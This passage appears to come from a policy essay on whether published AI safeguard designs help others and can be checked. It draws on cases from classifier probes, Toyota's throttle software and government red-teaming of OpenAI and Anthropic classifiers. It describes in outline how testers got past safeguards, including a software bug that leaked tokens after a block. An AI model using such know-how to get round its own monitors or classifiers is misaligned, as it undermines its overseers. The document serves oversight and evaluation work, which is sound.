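Classifiers are harder to reproduce, because their quality depends on what their builders train them to recognise. Superagent's *Open Constitution* is a small public project modelled on the linear probe that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026, rather than on Anthropic's first, separate input and output classifiers. It trains a probe on a model's internal activations to tell safe exchanges from unsafe ones, and pauses the model's answer when the estimated risk rises.

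Superagent's developers had to make choices that they could not take from any description of Anthropic's system. They picked a target model, Google's small Gemma 4 E2B, and decided which of its layers to read. They assembled training examples from public safety datasets and used 20,000 of them by default. They also had to define what counts as unsafe. Their labels depend on what the assistant does, not what the user wants, so a refusal of a malicious request counts as safe. Otherwise the probe might learn to flag any conversation about a dangerous subject.

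The developers openly document the project's gaps. The probe reads only the last token of an exchange, and they haven't reproduced Anthropic's training methods or built the stronger classifier that examines suspicious exchanges a second time. The missing classifier matters most because its second check makes many false alarms from the probe acceptable in Anthropic's system. A company that used the probe alone would have to refuse far more legitimate requests or let more dangerous ones through.

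Superagent calls the result a research prototype and gives no figures for how well it detects anything. Other builders can learn from it how a probe works and start from its code, but they don't get a tested safeguard. Code seems to have been the easier part to replace, as it was for the students who rebuilt GPT-2. Superagent lists a serious dataset as its next step.

### Wybitul's access controls

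Some proposals are only concepts. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) starts from a question that a filter can't classify by its content: which features of a virus's surface proteins do human antibodies recognise? Either a vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack might ask this. Since users can make up whatever they like in a conversation, Wybitul wants AI companies to verify their users' identities.

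A company would first divide sensitive knowledge into categories, with the help of experts, and decide what proof users need for each. General biology would stay open to everyone. Laboratory protocols might require proof of identity, which Wybitul says costs less than $2 per user, and the question about surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. The system would classify each answer while the model wrote it, then check whether the user had the right credentials. In unclear cases it could answer but keep a more detailed log.

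Wybitul estimates that even a crude version of the proposal, requiring verification for every question about pathogens, would affect only 0.85% of queries. This suggests the burden on users would be small, but not that the classification would work. He suggests three ways to do it. Training a separate model for each level of access would be too expensive. Confining each kind of knowledge to its own removable part of a model is an approach he describes as entirely theoretical. Adapting existing classifiers such as Anthropic's is the most practical, although a determined user may be able to exploit a classifier that is weaker than the model it guards.

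It is hard to tell whether anyone has built this particular framework, because companies were already doing something similar. Anthropic's safeguards report, from the same month as Wybitul's paper, describes staff who vet customers needing unfiltered access. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) had proposed vetting users. A month after Wybitul's paper, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggested classifiers that would let authorised researchers use a model's hacking abilities. If an AI company now introduced graded access with identity checks, it could have taken the idea from any of these, or from the ordinary practice of chemical suppliers.

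Wybitul's more original suggestion, the removable parts, would be easier to trace. It would also take a builder much more work, because they would have to find out whether the method works at all before getting any protection from it.

### A formula for safe driving

Road vehicles provide a longer record. Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes cameras, chips and software for driver assistance, published a mathematical model of safe driving in 2017 and kept its products proprietary. Its researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua called the model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. It turns common-sense rules, such as leaving enough room to stop, into formulas that a computer can check. For one car following another, the minimum safe distance is:

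$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

Here *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the time the rear car takes to respond. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at its hardest, *b_max*, while the rear car speeds up at rate *a* until it responds and then brakes at its gentlest, *b_min*. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before responding, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

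For example, two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with invented values of one second for *ρ*, 2 m/s² for *a* and 8 m/s² for *b_max*. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², it needs a gap of 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. At 6 m/s², it needs only about 36 metres. The formula can't be applied until somebody chooses these values, and cautious values can make a car leave such large gaps that it holds up traffic. Mobileye's researchers thought regulation should set the values.

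Other companies could use the RSS formula without Mobileye's software, because the formula can check the decisions of any driving system. In 2018 the Chinese company Baidu said it would add RSS to Apollo, its open platform for self-driving cars. Intel, which had bought Mobileye in 2017, released an open-source program that performs the calculations, so later users didn't have to work from the paper alone.

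Intel then took the idea to the IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards. An Intel engineer chaired the working group, which also included the self-driving company Waymo. Its standard, IEEE 2846, appeared in 2022. It lists the assumptions about other road users that any safety model like RSS should make explicit, such as how hard the car in front might brake, but it leaves the numerical values open and doesn't require anyone to use RSS. Competitors could agree on such a list more easily than on one company's formula. The standard therefore kept only the most general part of Mobileye's concept, after years of committee work by Intel, Mobileye's parent company.

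In March 2019, Nvidia, which makes chips for self-driving cars, announced its own model, Safety Force Field. Mobileye publicly accused Nvidia of copying RSS and changing the terminology, which Nvidia disputed. Both models check whether each vehicle can still avoid a collision if it follows a set safety procedure, and engineers working on the same physical problem could arrive at this idea independently. Publishing RSS either helped Nvidia build its model, despite Mobileye's objection to the lack of credit, or gave away less than Mobileye thought, because a capable competitor could develop the concept without it.

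Mobileye had commercial reasons to publish. RSS also defines who is to blame for a crash, and a carmaker is more likely to buy a self-driving system if regulators and courts accept a definition under which the system is rarely at fault. A developer whose product benefits from wide agreement on a design has a reason to keep promoting it long after publication, which few people who write safety papers have.

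### Locks on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. It also told the Soviet Union about them. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, so it was in their interest for Soviet weapons to have locks as well.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined this and later efforts in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). His cases include successes and failures in American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, identifies technical complexity and mutual trust as the key factors in his account. For a simple lock, sharing the idea that a weapon should need a code was enough, because Soviet engineers could build a coded switch without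 seeing an American one.

More complex protections require hands-on help, partly because of the tacit knowledge involved. Engineers can't give much advice on a lock that is deeply integrated into a warhead without discussing how the warhead works. Each side then risks exposing secrets unrelated to safety, so the two need a high degree of trust. American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together directly on warhead safety in the 1990s. American contacts with China's laboratories ended late in that decade amid accusations of espionage.

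The Soviet Union had its own reasons to want central control of its weapons and might have developed locks without being told about them. The contrast between simple and complex technology is more informative than any single case. It also implies that hands-on help is hardest to arrange for the protections that need it most.

The review relates Ding's findings to proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI", and the same contrast exists among AI safeguards. A filter that checks the text entering and leaving a model is separate software, so one developer can advise another on it without learning much about the other's model. A probe reads numbers inside the model, so anyone helping a competitor tune one would need access to those numbers, which the competitor may guard more closely than the probe itself. Probes take less compute to run, but rivals may find filter designs easier to share.

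### When an idea was enough

The builders who gained most from a bare concept already had nearly everything else they needed. Soviet engineers built nuclear weapons, and CaMeL's developers knew decades of security research and had AgentDojo to test their system on. Readers this capable are near the top of Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone and might have reached the idea on their own, so their use of it is easy to document but weak evidence that the publication made a difference.

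A published design was also more useful when builders could choose their own settings. A company can write its own CaMeL policies, and a regulator can pick its own values for RSS, without asking what the publisher uses. Builders can also choose their own settings for a probe, but this means assembling thousands of well-labelled examples, which is most of the work of building one.

These cases can't show how often published designs get used, because designs that nobody takes up leave few traces. If researchers published 100 designs and other builders used ten, someone looking back might hear of nine of those ten, since their users mention them, but only five of the 90 that went unused. Nine of the 14 known designs would have been used, which suggests a rate of 64% when the real rate is 10%. Companies that use a published design without saying so cause an error in the other direction, and nobody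 knows how many there are. A fairer test would be to take every safeguard design published in a given year and ask builders which ones they had tried, including those they gave up on.

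## What outsiders cannot check without the implementation

A company that builds its own version of a published design can test the result. Customers and regulators who rely on the publisher's own safeguard can use a conceptual-only release to assess whether the design would work if built as described. But a correct design can still fail through a programming mistake, a wrong setting or a faulty part, so they mostly have to trust the publisher that the deployed system follows the design and works.

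### A fault outside the classifiers

A small example is the one apparent success against Anthropic's prototype, reported in the January 2025 classifier paper. Sharma and colleagues explain in a footnote that the output classifier had flagged the harmful content, but a bug in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, or roughly a hundred words, before the answer stopped.

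Someone could have studied the paper's formula, prompt template and rule set without suspecting this fault. Even the classifier's code might not have helped, since the mistake was in the software that acted on the classifier's output. Sharma and colleagues concluded that red teamers should attack the deployment infrastructure as well as the classifiers. The fault affected a prototype, and outsiders know its cause only because Anthropic investigated it and published the explanation.

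### Two reviews of Toyota's software

Reviewers can miss things even when they have the source code. In the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle with sensors, wiring and software. Drivers of various Toyota models reported that their cars sped up by themselves, and some people blamed the electronics. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, asked NASA to investigate.

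NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes a throttle control system whose software kept multiple copies of important values in case one became corrupted. A second processor monitored the first, and five fail-safe modes could limit the engine or shut it down. NASA's engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of code and found no way the software could open the throttle by itself without leaving a fault code. But they wrote that the lack of proof "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of analysis or testing could prove such complex software free of errors.

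Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood was less cautious. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes him as saying, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Period."

NASA's software appendix says that its engineers studied the code from mid-April to mid-August 2010, on computers in offices that Toyota controlled, and agreed not to take any of it away. Toyota cooperated closely, flying in specialists and discussing more than 100 requests for information. But because time was short, NASA concentrated on one version of the software, for the four-cylinder 2005 Camry.

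The second review came out of lawsuits against Toyota, in which the plaintiffs' lawyers hired Michael Barr, an expert in embedded software. Barr (2013), in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, says he led seven engineers who read the code in a secure room in Maryland from January 2012. His trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, list several things he says NASA did not have or did not know.

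| | NASA | Barr's team |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The regulator | People suing Toyota |
| Time with the code | About 4 months | About 18 months |
| Code for the monitoring processor | Not provided, according to Barr | Reviewed |
| Share of the stack in use at worst | 41%, which Barr says was Toyota's figure | 94%, by the team's own analysis |
| Hardware correction of memory errors | Present, which Barr says is what NASA was told | Absent |
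| Conclusion about the software | Found no path to unintended acceleration, but could not rule it out | Found defects that could cause it |

The stack is a block of memory for temporary data. If it overflows, the excess can overwrite adjacent data. By Barr's figure, about 250 of the 4,096 bytes in Toyota's stack were free, compared with about 2,400 by the figure he says Toyota gave NASA. He also found that the software kept only one copy of some critical values, including the one that controlled how far the throttle opened.

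The fail-safes are an even better example of what an outline can hide. A diagram would show five of them, but according to Barr, all five ran inside the same software task that calculated the throttle setting. If that task stopped, the car could lose its normal throttle control and all five protections together. To notice this, a reader would need to know how Toyota had divided the software into tasks.

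Barr worked for one side in a lawsuit over a crash. His team's tests on cars showed what could happen once a task had stopped, but he acknowledged that he couldn't identify with complete certainty the defect that caused the crash. In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury found that software defects had caused it, killing a passenger, and Toyota then settled. NHTSA, however, rejected a request for a recall, writing in the Federal Register (2016) that nobody, including consultants who had testified against the software, had identified a specific and reproducible mechanism that produces unintended acceleration.

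It therefore remains disputed whether Toyota's software caused any crashes. The reviews still show how much reviewers' findings depend on which code they get, how long they have it and which of the owner's statements they check for themselves. People outside the reviews could check even less. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a critic of the official inquiry, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to determine how it and NASA had reached their conclusions.

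NASA also found a hardware fault that reading the code would not have revealed. Its engineers took apart a faulty accelerator pedal from a car whose owner had complained, and found tiny hairs of tin growing inside. One of them had partly short-circuited two signals that were supposed to be independent. NASA didn't think this explained the large, sudden accelerations that drivers reported, but found that such a fault could interfere with one of the fail-safe modes under certain conditions.

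### What government testers received in 2025

AI companies have given some government testers much more than they publish. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) says that UK AISI began testing its safeguards against biological misuse in May of that year. OpenAI gave the testers:

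- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released
- versions of its models with some guardrails removed
- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations

OpenAI also switched off individual protections so the testers could examine others separately, and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. The two teams met roughly once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product's software, correcting how it enforced its policies and training its classifiers further.

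Some of the problems arose because OpenAI had misconfigured the finished product, which left certain content unchecked. Like Anthropic's 128-token fault, they were faults in how a safeguard connected to the service around it. OpenAI says testing the whole product was especially useful.

CAISI tested a different product, ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites for its user. Early access helped CAISI understand the architecture, and it later tested the released version. It found two new security weaknesses and at first thought they were harmless, but then established that an attacker could have exploited them in combination with another technique. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

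Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mentions "a range of vulnerabilities" but doesn't say how many. Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its classifiers, details of their architecture, lists of known weaknesses and specific examples of forbidden requests. The testers could also see the classifiers' scores, which showed how close each attempt had come to succeeding. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses the testers found, but it restructured the safeguard in response to one of them, because a narrow repair would have left similar weaknesses open. Access to the implementation therefore also exposed a problem in the design, which Anthropic had published in outline months earlier.

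Everyone involved considers the access valuable. Anthropic says the access let testers concentrate on promising areas instead of searching blindly. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says its evaluations benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits the work with concrete security improvements, but refers readers to the companies' posts to learn what they were. The public account of what the testers found and what the companies fixed therefore comes mainly from the companies.

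Nobody ran a comparison in which equally skilled testers attacked the same safeguards using only public documents, so the value of the access must be inferred from what the testers found and how they say they found it. UK AISI's team also had specialist knowledge, several months to work and no risk of being banned, and any of these could explain some of the results. A developer could measure the effect of access by randomly splitting testers into two groups with the same working hours and giving only one group the internal material.

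The number of reports also doesn't measure the danger to the public. OpenAI points out that real attackers have neither the internal material nor protection from bans, so some of the failures would have been much harder for them to find. By the end of the main testing period, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the full system. It set off many alarms while developing them, and OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they succeeded.

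Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's testing has since expanded to include Google, Microsoft and xAI, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have renegotiated their agreements.

### How much to tell an evaluator

"Access" can mean anything from an ordinary user account to the complete system. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates it into access to the model, information about it and time to do the work. The paper divides the information into four kinds, including how the developer prevents harm, and describes three levels of disclosure for each.

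| Disclosure about safeguards | What the evaluator receives | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | A list of safeguards, the types of incident tracked and known vulnerabilities | A general picture of the developer's approach, with little to help an attacker | The evaluator can't verify much |
| Substantial | How filters and monitors fit together, how accurate they are and when they intervene | The evaluator can look for gaps and check claims about robustness | A leak would help people look for ways around the safeguards |
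| Comprehensive | Direct access to the classifiers, their training data and internal rules such as who on the staff may use what | The evaluator can test each part and the company's own procedures | A leak would expose precise details, such as collections of attack prompts |

Anthropic's January 2025 paper disclosed much of what the middle level offers, including the architecture and refusal rates, which makes it easier to identify what remains secret. One remaining secret is the filter threshold, whose classification is the least settled. Charnock and colleagues include filter thresholds in substantial disclosure, but reserve them for the highest of their three overall access levels, which combine information with model access and time.

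At the lowest access level, evaluators can send the model requests and read its answers, including with safety filters switched off. The middle level adds limited technical access, such as seeing the classifiers' responses and training the model further. Charnock and colleagues place the work by CAISI and UK AISI at this middle level. The highest level gives evaluators access to the model's internal calculations and the classifiers themselves. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators testing a company's closed model with this highest level of access.

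More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for a lack of another. Evaluators with only a week can't make much use of thousands of pages of documents. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have at least 20 working days even at the lowest level of access, but note that some outside teams had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. NASA had four months with Toyota's software and still had to leave out parts that Barr's team later examined. Some hidden weaknesses are also very hard to find by questioning a model, even with all its documentation.

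Charnock and colleagues believe that companies can probably manage the risks of sharing more, for instance by letting evaluators view sensitive material only under supervision. They based their access levels on existing research, discussions with experts and companies' public statements, so they may have missed access that companies grant privately. Their paper mainly covers testing what a model can do, and they didn't measure how many more safeguard failures evaluators find at each level.

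### Testing without any disclosure

A developer that wants to keep its implementation secret can argue that outsiders don't need it, because they can attack the live system and the developer can pay them for what they find. This tests what people actually use, including connecting software that nobody thought to describe, without requiring the developer to hand over documents that might leak. The 128-token fault supports this argument, because it came to light in a paid programme whose participants didn't have the code. Anthropic says public programmes bring in many varied reports from a wide range of people, while expert teams are better at finding subtle problems that require deep technical knowledge.

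Rare failures are hard to find this way. NASA put reports of unintended acceleration at about one for every 1.4 billion miles of driving. Toyota told NASA that it had tested complete systems over about 35 million miles. At the reported rate, that much driving would produce an average of 0.025 cases, so Toyota had roughly a one in 40 chance of seeing even one. More generally, if *n* independent tests produce no failures, the highest failure rate *p* that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is given by:

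$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If each mile counts as a test, 35 million trouble-free miles would rule out only failures more frequent than about one in 12 million miles, which is about 120 times the rate at which drivers reported the problem. Human red teamers do better than random tests because they look for weak points, but the formula shows roughly how little a clean result can prove.

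Outsiders also have trouble checking backup protections, because these matter only when something else has failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a main filter stops 99% of attacks and a backup stops 90% of the rest. Together they let through one attack in 1,000. If a configuration mistake disables the backup, one in 100 gets through. A tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes when the backup works and a 37% chance when it doesn't, so seeing none is weak evidence that the backup works. If the developer switches off the main filter, ten attempts are enough, because a working backup will almost certainly stop most of them and a disabled one will stop none. This is why it was useful for OpenAI to turn off individual protections for UK AISI. Barr's team likewise had to make software tasks fail before it could see whether Toyota's fail-safes would respond.

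An outsider may also be unable to observe a safeguard. A tester can see whether a chatbot answers, but can't see whether a monitor raised an alert, whether anyone read it or how strictly the company controls its own employees' access. A ban on the tester's account shows that some part of the monitoring worked. If no ban follows, the system may have missed the attack, or staff may have noticed it and decided to keep watching.

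Finding a failure is also easier than explaining it. Millions of drivers were in effect testing Toyota's cars every day, and NHTSA received 3,054 complaints of unintended acceleration in Toyotas between 2000 and 2010. More than half of the Camry complaints that NASA studied described a large throttle opening with no known cause. NASA also found that complaints increased after publicity, so the number of complaints didn't reliably show how often the cars malfunctioned. Investigators still needed the code and the parts to look for a cause.

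Even a thorough public test usually starts after release, when people are already relying on the safeguard. Charnock and colleagues write that limits on how many requests a user may send can leave testers with too few results for reliable statistics. These limits also make it harder for attackers to infer a secret rule, so a developer that tightens them for security makes its safeguard harder for outsiders to test.

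## When publishing a design is only a signal

People who can't check a safeguard may judge the company that developed it instead, and take a published design as a sign that the company is careful. That sign is reliable only if careless companies don't publish similar designs. Economists have studied the same problem in hiring, where employers look for signs of abilities they can't observe directly.

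### Costly signals and cheap talk

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how education could help an employer choose between applicants even if it didn't make anyone better at the job. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Reaching education level *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a certain level, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers do better without the education if 1 > 2 − *y\**, and the more productive ones do better with it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when:

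$$1 < y^* < 2$$

If *y\** is 1.5, less productive workers would have only 0.5 left after paying for their education, so they skip it and take a wage of 1. More productive workers would have 1.25 left, so they get the education, and the employer is right to believe that educated workers are worth more. If education cost everyone the same, all the workers would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

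A costly signal therefore has to cost an insincere actor more than a sincere one. A 200-page safety report may be expensive to produce, but it is a poor signal if a careless company can pay for one just as easily.

Cheap talk is a claim that a speaker can make without direct loss, whether or not it is true. Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain in *Cheap Talk* that it can still be informative. In their example, a company wants to give Sally a demanding job if she is very able and an easier one if she isn't. If Sally would also be happiest in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie about her ability. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, the company learns nothing when she says she is able.

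The same safety document can be believable to one reader and not to another. Two developers facing the same attackers both benefit if their engineers know which designs failed, so each has some reason to be honest with the other, at least where they don't compete. Customers and regulators have less reason to believe what a developer tells them, because it wants them to think it is careful whether or not it is.

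### A careful and a careless developer

Suppose a reputation for being careful is worth $10 million to an AI developer (an invented figure), through extra contracts and lighter scrutiny. One developer tests its safeguards thoroughly and another hardly tests its own. Each must decide whether to publish a safety design.

Preparing the document costs *c*. If someone shows that its claims are false, the developer loses *L*. The chance of this is *p* for the careless developer and *q* for the careful one, which might make an honest mistake or face an unfair accusation. If *B* is the value of the reputation, publication distinguishes the two developers only when:

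$$c + qL < B < c + pL$$

| Invented release (amounts in $ million) | *c* | *L* | *q* | *p* | Cost to the careful developer | Cost to the careless developer | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept only | 1 | 40 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Test results that few people can check | 2 | 40 | 1% | 5% | 2.4 | 4 | Both |
| Test results with outside inspection | 2 | 40 | 2% | 40% | 2.8 | 18 | Only the careful one |
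| Outside inspection, but a small penalty | 2 | 5 | 2% | 40% | 2.1 | 4 | Both |
| Outside inspection and many unfair accusations | 2 | 40 | 25% | 40% | 12 | 18 | Neither |

The conceptual document costs both developers the same because neither needs a working safeguard to write it. The careless one can take a good design from published research and describe it well. Readers may eventually realise this and, if they think half of publishers are careful, give each one only half the credit. The careful developer then gains $4 million instead of $9 million, but it still publishes because readers would take silence as a bad sign.

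Test results help readers only if a bluff is likely to fail. When they cost $2 million to prepare and exposure costs $40 million, bluffing stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure passes 20%. Several things can raise that chance:

- **Specific claims.** A company can defend the words "extensively tested" after almost any failure. It can't do the same with a stated refusal rate if someone measures a different one.
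- **Later inspection.** Michael Barr could dispute the memory figure that he says Toyota gave NASA because his team later read the code. An assurance that there was plenty of memory would have been harder to contradict.
- **Expert criticism.** Experts can find faults in a design from its description, as CaMeL's developers did with Simon Willison's two models. They can't tell from the description whether a company has built the design properly.

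Exposure must also harm the developer. *Decoding Intentions*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, examines how governments and companies can make their intentions in AI believable. It describes a credible signal as a promise that would bring political, reputational or financial harm to anyone who broke it. Legal liability for misleading statements can add to that harm. The report also acknowledges that such signals can conflict with security, as they do when a developer publishes a safeguard's details.

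Most safety claims can be faked, but faking them has drawbacks for the speaker. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models claims of this kind. The speaker may risk audits and penalties, have to work to falsify the evidence, or dislike lying. When these drawbacks are small, speakers exaggerate a great deal and listeners learn to discount what they hear, so a speaker who doesn't exaggerate seems worse than they are. For example, if other companies all call their safeguards "robust", customers may think poorly of one that calls its own "fairly robust".

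Stricter penalties for lying make statements more accurate, but in Kartik's model the best speakers still all make the same claims. Strict penalties might therefore help readers tell weak developers from strong ones, but not rank the strongest.

### The charge of safety-washing

Safety-washing means presenting something as progress on safety when it makes little difference to safety. Several kinds of critics accuse companies of it, including researchers who want them to do more safety work.

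*Safetywashing* (2024) applies the charge to benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Scores on some safety benchmarks rise as models become generally more capable, so a company can report them as safety progress without having worked on safety specifically. The paper attributes this partly to public relations and partly to a habit of treating whatever safety teams produce as safety research. It advises developers to claim safety improvements only when these are separate from gains in general capability. A builder who credited CaMeL with GPT-5.5's resistance to attacks would not meet that standard, because GPT-5.5 had resisted the attacks without CaMeL.

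*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) connects safety-washing with companies that treat safety as box-ticking. These companies may relabel unrelated research as safety work because they don't understand the risks well.

Critics concerned with AI's present harms have a broader objection. *AI Safety* (2024) argues that a shallow idea of "safe AI" could give large technology companies cover for pursuing profit. Its examples of harm include racist predictive policing, discriminatory insurance pricing and software that keeps gig workers' pay low. Better test results for a weapons filter wouldn't answer this objection, because even a perfect filter would leave those harms unchanged.

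The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, focuses on what companies do with their promises. No company scored above a C+ in its July 2026 safety index. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the evaluators found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments.

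All these criticisms can apply to conceptual-only releases, but a sincere company can also publish a poor one. A description of a real safeguard can be too vague to be useful without being misleading. It becomes safety-washing if the company encourages readers to trust the safeguard more than the evidence justifies.

### How twelve safety frameworks scored

The most detailed comparison of companies' written commitments comes from SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, with firm promises scoring higher than phrases such as "we may consider".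 Two researchers scored the policies first and two others reviewed the scores. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have written much stronger frameworks without inventing new practices.

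The companies did particularly badly on showing that their safeguards worked. None scored above 25% for evidence that its protections against misuse would be good enough. All 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. Such a promise would have been a good costly signal, since a company with weak safeguards has more to fear from an independent report.

Stelling and colleagues set a deliberately demanding standard for a young industry, so the low scores don't mean the companies had hardly any safeguards. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third of the 12. More importantly, the researchers scored only what companies wrote, so scores would be too low for companies that document little of their good work and too high for those that promise a lot and do little. A company could get credit for setting a danger threshold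 that is too high to catch anything.

Some promises are also easier to make for companies whose models are far from dangerous, because they can promise strict measures for dangerous models and expect never to have to carry them out. This may partly explain why, on 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five that led in model capabilities scored highest. These companies may also have better practices that the leaders could copy.

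Anthropic's framework scored 90% for promising staff an anonymous way to report breaches and a policy protecting them from retaliation. Another company could publish the same promises with a weak or even fake system behind them. Releasing the full internal policy wouldn't prove that the system works, because that depends on whether managers uphold the policy and staff feel able to use it.

A company may have a good policy and still not publish all of it. Economic models predict full disclosure when nobody can lie and publishing takes no effort and carries no risk: the best companies reveal everything, which makes the next best look bad until they do the same, and so on. But reviewing an internal document for release takes time, and critics may seize on a misreading of it. The careful developer in the last row of the invented table stays silent for this reason. Silence is even harder to interpret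 when publishing would help attackers. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 Chinese model releases it examined but, as The Indian Express notes, the companies could have run tests privately.

### Broken and weakened promises

Outsiders can sometimes compare a company's promise with what it did. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document where developers usually report them. Its draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattack skills, and the final framework left the thresholds out.

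Stelling and colleagues also found weaker wording elsewhere in the two frameworks that were revised during their study. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three councils that would oversee decisions, but the next version referred only to an "appropriate governance function". The companies may have changed only the text and kept or even improved their practices, but outsiders can't tell without an explanation of each change.

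In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally, but it publicly explained its reasons at length. Readers who disagreed at least had an argument to respond to.

A promise can also be accurate for a company's public product but not apply to the models it runs internally. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reported in October on a warning from Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI. Chan said that inside AI companies "internal safeguards have not been deployed" in some cases, and that published evaluations may not have represented how the companies used their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged that some safeguards were off during internal tests that led to security incidents at other companies.

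Chan gave no figure for how often this happens. Testers sometimes have good reason to turn off a filter, to find out what the model can do without it. But then something else has to contain the model, and a published account of the filter doesn't cover that other safeguard. A reader who took Anthropic's classifier papers as a description of every Claude model in use would have been wrong, even if everything in the papers was true.

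### What the transparency index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their main models, including the data and computing behind them. Its third edition came out in December 2025 and was still the latest in October 2026. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. They asked companies to submit reports and collected the information themselves for six that didn't.

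The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Part of the fall came from the index itself, because the team changed the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several of them stricter. The share of companies that agreed to submit reports also dropped from 74% to 30%. Still, some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

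Wan and colleagues note that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. They suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one. In the two-developer example, *B* would be large for reaching a respectable score and small for any improvement beyond it. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored higher, perhaps because business customers ask for this information before they buy.

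The index has the same limit as the scoring of frameworks. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out that the index measures what a company discloses, not how good its model is. For example, companies often reported safety evaluations, but in too little detail for others to repeat them.

### What a signal can still achieve

Even a document written mainly for appearances can lead to better safeguards. Unlike the workers in Spence's example, who can't change how productive they are, a careless company can become more careful. Suppose the careless developer could do its missing safety work for $6 million. Publishing honestly under outside inspection would then cost it $8.8 million altogether, less than the $10 million it would gain, so it would have a reason to do the work even if it cared only about its reputation.

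Publishing also creates a record. People could criticise xAI over Grok 4's missing model card because xAI had publicly committed to sharing results, and they could see that Google DeepMind's framework had become vaguer by comparing it with the earlier public version. But a company that expects critics or courts to hold it to what it publishes can choose wording that commits it to less.

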